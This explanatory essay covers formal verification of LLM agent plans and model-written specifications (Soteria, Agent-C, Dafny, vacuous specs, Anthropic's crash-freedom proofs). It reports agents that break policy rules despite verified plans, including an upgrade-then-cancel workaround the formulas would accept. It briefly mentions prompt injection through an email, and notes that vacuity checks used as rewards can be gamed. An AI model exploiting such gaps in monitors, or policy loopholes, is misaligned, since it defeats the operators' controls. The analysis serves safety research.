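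An agent can still break a rule after verification, either because Dafny did not prove every rule for the plan or because the agent did not follow the plan. The second reason probably matters more here. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini failed to produce a fully verified plan in only 3 of 68 cases, yet without the monitor it broke a rule in 10 of the 50 tasks. Unless far more plans failed verification in that run, the agent must usually have had a verified plan and not followed it.

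These figures support the distinction Dantas and colleagues draw between verifying a plan and enforcing rules at runtime. Dafny's proof covers only the plan's traces, and an agent allowed to call any tool can produce others.

The ablation doesn't include an agent with a monitor but no verified plan, so it doesn't measure how much the plan adds. Perfect conformance may not require a verified plan. In Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a solver checks each tool call as the model generates it, and the model has to produce a different call if the first would break a rule. Agent-C also reached 100% conformance on an earlier version of the airline and shop tasks. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. He and colleagues mention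 Agent-C but didn't test it. The two papers used different models and rules, so we can't tell from their results whether a verified plan improves on a good monitor.

### Making the agent follow the plan

Soteria has a strict mode for high-stakes work, in which the agent can take only the transitions the plan allows. If the agent tries to cancel when the plan requires the flown-flight check, the system blocks the cancellation and lists the available actions. Every run therefore follows the verified plan, as with the care robot when D ⊆ C. Strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and doesn't use the monitor.

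Strict mode also blocks harmless actions. Suppose the customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, and the plan covers only the cancellation. In normal mode the agent can still do the lookup, because reading a reservation breaks no rule, but strict mode blocks it. Customers would also get no help with a request if the model couldn't write a verifiable plan for it. He and colleagues describe strict mode but report no results for it.

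In strict mode, the cancellation plan leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. The guards determine the branch, and the plan's variables supply the inputs for each call, so an ordinary program could carry out the plan. Meijer proposes this in *Guardians of the Agents*. A model writes a workflow, a tool verifies it, and an interpreter or compiler runs it. If the workflow only fetches and summarises emails, a hidden instruction in one of them can't add a step that sends the summary to a stranger, because the steps were already fixed when the email arrived.

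A language model writes the summary, so the instruction could still distort it. Soteria's plans can also leave a step to a model, for instance choosing flights with enough seats. Dafny then assumes that the choice meets a stated condition, and Soteria tests it when the model answers. If the model's answers keep failing the test, the run halts.

### Reading a file after writing it

One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read every file back after writing it. A monitor that examines only the next action can't enforce this rule. In one test without a guardrail, Gemini listed some experiment results, wrote a file and finished without opening the file.

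Verifying a plan before it runs works well for such rules. Soteria's plans contain no loops, so every path ends and "eventually" means "before the path ends". Dafny can then reject any plan in which the agent might write a file and finish without reading it.

This guarantees that the plan includes the reading, but an agent in the normal mode may skip it. Soteria's monitor checks for unmet obligations when the task ends, after the agent has written the file. Agent-C also allows rules about later actions, and Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally has obeyed them. An agent therefore can't end a run normally with a file unread, but the rules don't force it to read the file.

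The rule itself is modest. An agent that wrote nonsense, read it back and noticed nothing would comply.

### Tools that do what their contracts state

Dafny verifies plans using only the tools' contracts. Suppose the tool that checks that no flight has been flown uses yesterday's data and returns "true" for a customer who flew this morning. The plan and the monitor would then both allow the cancellation, because both rely on the tool's result. The doorway robot had the same problem with a faulty sensor.

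Soteria catches some of these errors by comparing each result with the tool's postcondition. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, Soteria aborts the run, because its proofs assumed this couldn't happen. But the comparison happens after the tool has acted, and it only detects errors that appear in the result. If the tool reports a successful cancellation but the database never records it, the run continues.

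### Conformance to Soteria's own rules

The zeros in the ablation table are counts of violations of the same formulas that Soteria's monitor enforces, so a working monitor should score close to zero by construction. The formulas also require a particular procedure, so an agent that read the flight dates in a reservation and correctly concluded that the customer hadn't flown would still commit a violation if it didn't call the checking tool.

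A language model drafted the formulas from the companies' policies, and the researchers compared them with the policies clause by clause and wrote the missing ones. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 98 formulas. While auditing the benchmark results, the researchers corrected further mistakes and added rules they had missed. These changes make the final count of violations more accurate, but a company that adopts Soteria won't have benchmark results to help it find its own mistakes before customers do.

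The published formulas still leave gaps. The airline lets customers cancel business-class reservations, and in one test an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but the formulas as printed would accept it if the agent looked up the upgraded reservation and ran the check for flown flights before cancelling. Another rule sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but its formula accepts either amount in either case, so an agent that paid $100 per passenger for every delay could still score 100% for conformance.

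## Verified programs whose specifications were written by a model

Soteria's formula for compensation accepts $100 per passenger where the airline pays $50, even though people had compared the formulas with the written policy. Some systems for generating verified code skip that comparison. A language model writes the program, the specification and the proof, and the user learns only that the verifier accepted the result.

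Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the model replies with this Dafny code:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, that the list isn't empty. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, that the result m satisfies `MaxCorrect`, which here means only that m is at least 0. The function always returns 0, so Dafny accepts it. For the list 5, 3, 7 the answer is wrong. Dafny would even reject a correct function, because the largest number in the list −3, −1 is −1 and the specification forbids negative results. The intended postcondition is

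m ∈ nums ∧ ∀x ∈ nums: x ≤ m,

and with this one Dafny rejects the function that returns 0.

Strictly, a specification is vacuous if every program satisfies it, as when the body of `MaxCorrect` is just `true`. People also use the word for specifications like the one above, which constrain the program but not in a useful way. If the model left out the `ensures` line, Dafny would still check that the program terminates and never reads past the end of the list, but would check nothing about the result.

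An impossible assumption, such as contradictory constraints on a planning program, makes any conclusion provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim becomes provable.

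### Accepted programs without a postcondition

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how much verifiers had proved about the programs they accepted. They reproduced Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula's 2025 method, in which a model writes a Dafny program, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each of 1,447 programming problems.

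The audit separates three questions. The first is whether the verifier accepts the program, and the second is whether any postcondition refers to the specification. The third is whether the specification captures what the user wanted. A short program, the ensures-binding gate, answers the second question in under ten milliseconds. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be a method's `ensures` clauses, Preds(S) the names of the predicates and functions that the separate specification file S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in clause Eᵢ. The gate accepts the method if

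n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i ∃p ∈ Preds(S): p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ).

So there must be at least one postcondition, and at least one must mention something from the specification.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that pass the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
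| Programs written that pass the tests | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. On LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three sets by test results, Dafny accepted 9,731 programs, of which 9,448 compiled and could be tested. About 38% of those gave wrong answers or otherwise failed. None of these failures was a verification error, because the specifications did not require the answers to be correct.

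Much of this probably comes from the prompt. The example that Li and colleagues showed the model, which the audit copied word for word, has no postcondition and instead lists expected results in `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these are true during the proof and tests them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of summarising such a pipeline by its acceptance rate, rather than the pipeline itself. They tested only one model and one prompt, so they can't separate the model's influence from the prompt's.

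The gate is also a crude test of whether a postcondition is meaningful. It rejects a good postcondition such as `ensures r == 2 * x`, because it uses no names from the specification file, but accepts the `MaxCorrect` example above. The 1.9% on HumanEval therefore doesn't measure the share of meaningful proofs. The 5.3% is better evidence, because nothing is proved about the result of a method without a postcondition. Programs with a postcondition passed the HumanEval tests less often than the others (80% versus 94%), but the model may have written postconditions mainly for the harder problems.

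### Correct programs with inadequate specifications

Vempaty and colleagues also examined their own system, VCG, which has separate agents for the specification, the program and the proof. In an early version, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the gate. The team then built the gate into VCG, so everything it delivers as verified has passed the gate.

This version wrote Rust programs for two further sets of problems. On the first, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced a program with every component verified, and 124 of these programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the second, from the VeriContest benchmark, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts produced a fully verified program, and 229 of these (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Such failures could come from a specification that demands too little, an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or a mistake in the tests. The audit did not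 establish which causes were the most common.

Post2Exe, a check included in VeriContest, tests specifications directly by turning each postcondition into a small program and running it on outputs known to be right or wrong. For the list 5, 3, 7, it might run `MaxCorrect` on the wrong output 0 and reject the specification because `MaxCorrect` accepts that output. The benchmark also compares the precondition with a reference. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed all of the benchmark's checks.

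The other 781 programs passed both the verifier and every test, so most of them presumably failed because of their specifications. Their proofs may be valid but contribute little, because a wrong program could have satisfied the same specification. This finding is more serious than the 15% that failed tests, because a team that looked only at test results would count all 1,316 programs as successes and might then rely on their specifications when changing them later.

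### Proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger project, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project, a collaboration with the formal methods company Theorem, avoided having a model invent its specifications.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzz testing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library function. According to the Russian-language OpenNET news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes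 causes a failure.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines the property more precisely as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition that a programmer wrote into the code and expects to hold). Claude proved this for 239 entry points. The fuzz tests already specified which functions to examine and how to call them, and hardly anyone would dispute that programs should not crash. The proofs extend that requirement from the inputs tried in fuzzing to every input below the limit.

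The proofs total about 180 million lines of code for Rocq, a theorem prover similar to Lean. The proof for a single compiled program with 18,000 machine instructions took around 600,000 lines. No one has to read all this because Rocq checks it. A reviewer would instead read the fuzz test, the definition of a failure and the mathematical model of the machine.

A program that can crash cannot be proved crash-free, so failed proof attempts helped reveal bugs. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including some security holes, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs make the program write outside its allocated memory.

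The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, inputs below 64 megabytes, and a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors, and a library compiled for x86 needs its own proof because its instructions are different. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what may be the first published proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, and notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V. Verifying compiled code takes more work than verifying source code, but it removes the need to trust the compiler.

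Not crashing is also a modest requirement. A compression library that returned an empty file for every input would meet it, unless the fuzz test asserted that the original file can be recovered. Claude proved a stronger property for one library, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. The standard is written in English, so this result also depends on someone having translated it into logic correctly.

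### How often a translation keeps its meaning

The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the planning problems that language models translated from English into PDDL had the right meaning. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, J.P. Morgan researchers Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a plan in English and had it write a transition system and a temporal-logic formula of the form F goal. The model checker NuSMV then determined whether the plan was valid. By contrast with the survey's figures, GPT-5 achieved an F1 score of 96.3% in this study.

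These figures measure different things because the PDDL benchmark compares the translation with the English text, while Ramani and colleagues compared only the final verdict, valid or invalid, with the correct one. A verdict can be right even when the translation is wrong. Suppose the model leaves out the rule that the man in the Spanner domain needs a spanner to tighten a nut. If the plan has him pick one up anyway, the checker will still correctly report that the plan is valid. Ramani and colleagues noticed translations that passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent, but did not count them.

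The F1 score combines precision P, the share of accepted plans that really are valid, and recall R, the share of valid plans that the system accepts:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

GPT-5 had a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 93.3%. About 58% of the plans were valid, so a system that always answered "valid" would have an F1 score of about 73%. GPT-5's scores exclude the 6.87% of cases in which its output was unusable, mostly because of syntax errors. Counting these cases as mistakes would lower its accuracy from 95.9% to 89.3%.

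The PDDL figures may come from outdated models, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low. Newer results are better, but scores still depend heavily on how strict the test is. The table below takes two of its three studies from a summary by Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, and the third, on Claude Code, from ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research papers.

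| What the models wrote | Looser test | Passed | Stricter test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level mathematics in Lean | It compiles | 89.5% | It states the intended claim | 60.5% |
| Descriptions of existing systems in TLA+, a specification language | The syntax is correct | nearly 100% | It matches the system's code | about 46% |
| Specifications for programming problems | It is "arguably valid" | 98.8% | The benchmark's scoring also accepts it | 81.3% |

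In the TLA+ study, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude largely reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A model that has seen a famous specification many times may reproduce it even when asked to describe something else. An ordinary company's refund policy has no famous version to copy, but that doesn't make it easier to translate into a specification.

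The last row could mean that Claude now writes good specifications for almost every short programming problem, or that the looser judgement was too lenient. The benchmark scores specifications by their equivalence to a reference, which might also reject some sound ones.

### Reviewing a specification clause by clause

The most direct remedy is for a person to compare the formulas with the original text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) divides this comparison into checks for coverage (every relevant requirement appears in the formal rules) and faithfulness (every rule follows from the requirement it encodes). The system first splits the written policy into numbered requirements, so a reviewer can look for requirements without a rule and read each rule beside its source.

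In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, reviewers also found it significantly easier to compare the English theorems from a cryptography paper with their Lean versions when they placed the two side by side. The theorem prover exposed an error in the cryptography paper, which stated a slightly stronger form of secrecy than one of its protocols provides. Writing the foundational definitions was harder than producing the proofs.

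Reviewing a specification requires people who understand both the logic and the subject, and even they miss things, as Soteria's researchers did. Reviewers also tend to see a formula's intended meaning rather than its actual one. In *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, a model wrote a precondition that a number k must be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list, when it should have also allowed k to equal that number. A reader could easily miss this one-symbol difference, but a test case in which the two numbers were equal exposed it.

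Reviewers have less to read if reliable specifications already exist. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, took their specifications from existing libraries of formal cryptography. Conventional tools translated the Rust code into Lean, and AI systems wrote only the proofs. Such libraries don't exist for most other work.

### Vacuity checks and deliberately broken programs

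Software can detect some useless specifications without knowing what the user wanted. A solver can look for one run that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. If no run satisfies the formula, the specification is impossible to meet, and if no run violates it, the specification rules nothing out. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) applies satisfiability and non-triviality checks to temporal-logic formulas that a model has translated from English, and uses the results as rewards in training the model.

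A similar check on assumptions would have caught the claim about 3ˣ = 5, since no natural number x satisfies that equation. But `MaxCorrect` passes, because some results are at least 0 and others are not. Vacuity checks take little work and should always be run, but passing one is only weak evidence that a formula is correct. If they are used as a training reward, a model can earn it with any formula that is neither impossible to satisfy nor trivially true, including a wrong one, unless the training also rewards the right meaning.

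An engineer can test a specification more rigorously by adding a fault to a program that passes the check and running the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification doesn't rule out that fault. For example, if an engineer deleted `phone_help` from the care robot's rule for phoning after a fall, the verifier would still accept the robot. The engineer would then learn before deployment that the requirement concerns the belief `called`, not the call itself.

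Post2Exe applies the same principle to wrong outputs instead of wrong programs. Both methods depend on choosing good faults. Someone who tested `MaxCorrect` only with the output −1 would conclude that it rejects wrong answers. Some changes to a program are harmless, such as swapping two rules that never apply at the same time. The verifier correctly accepts these, so a person or another tool has to separate them from those that reveal a gap in the specification.

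### Comparing independent translations

Two models, or two people, can translate the same sentence separately into formulas φ₁ and φ₂. A solver then searches for a case that satisfies one formula but not the other:

(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂)

The solver either proves that the two translations agree in every case or returns a concrete case where they differ. For Soteria's compensation rule, if a second translation allowed the $100 payment only for cancellations, the solver would return a delayed flight with a $100 payment. An airline employee who can't read logic could immediately tell from this example which translation is right.

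Agreement is good evidence only if the translators make different mistakes. If each gets 10% of sentences wrong and the mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of them. But if a sentence is ambiguous, two models with similar training may well misread it the same way, and comparing their translations won't reveal the mistake.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* checks whether a formal rule is faithful to the original clause by translating the rule back into English. One model receives only the rule and the clause number, and describes what the rule requires. The system then compares this description with the original clause. The model must not see the clause, because it could repeat the clause instead of describing the rule.

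The system also compares the finished rules with a language model that reads the policy and judges individual tool calls. The paper acknowledges that this measures consistency with the model's interpretation of the policy. Such judges are not reliable enough to make the final decision. In a study of Rust specifications that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language-model judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

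### One translation or a thousand

All these remedies take time, so it matters how many translations there are to check. Suppose a translation has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a company handles 1,000 tasks. If a model translates the policy once, before deployment, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 tasks run under a faulty specification. If it makes a new translation for each task and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one faulty translation is

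1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

The expected number of affected tasks is ten in both cases. Without review, translating in advance is therefore no safer on average, and each failure is worse. Its advantage is that it needs far less review. If a review takes half an hour and catches nine errors in ten, one review reduces the expected number of affected tasks from ten to one. Achieving the same reduction at runtime would require 1,000 reviews, or 500 hours. A correction made in advance also carries over to later tasks, unlike a correction to a single runtime translation.

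The system that Ramani and colleagues tested makes a new translation for every plan. Their results imply that out of 1,000 plans, GPT-5 would produce unusable output for about 69 and lead the model checker to a wrong verdict on about 38. Judging the plans directly, without translating them, took GPT-5 a third of the time and would give only four wrong verdicts. Most of the additional errors with the model checker came from rejecting valid plans. It would accept about three invalid plans, compared with two under direct judgment. On this benchmark, the model checker added no measurable safety, because the translation introduced more errors than the exact check removed.

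A formal rule must also be enforced to be useful. *VERAFI* (2025) uses a model to translate requirements for a financial agent into logical formulas, each paired with an English version. The system puts both versions into the agent's prompt as guidance but does not check the agent's answers against them, so even a perfect translation does not guarantee that the answers meet the requirements.

When a task needs a specification at runtime, people can still review most of it in advance. Before deployment, a company could write and check a formula such as "no payment above the limit L to supplier S" and let the model fill in only L and S. The model might enter the wrong supplier, but it couldn't remove the limit from the rule. Ordinary code could also check both values against the company's records before a payment goes out.
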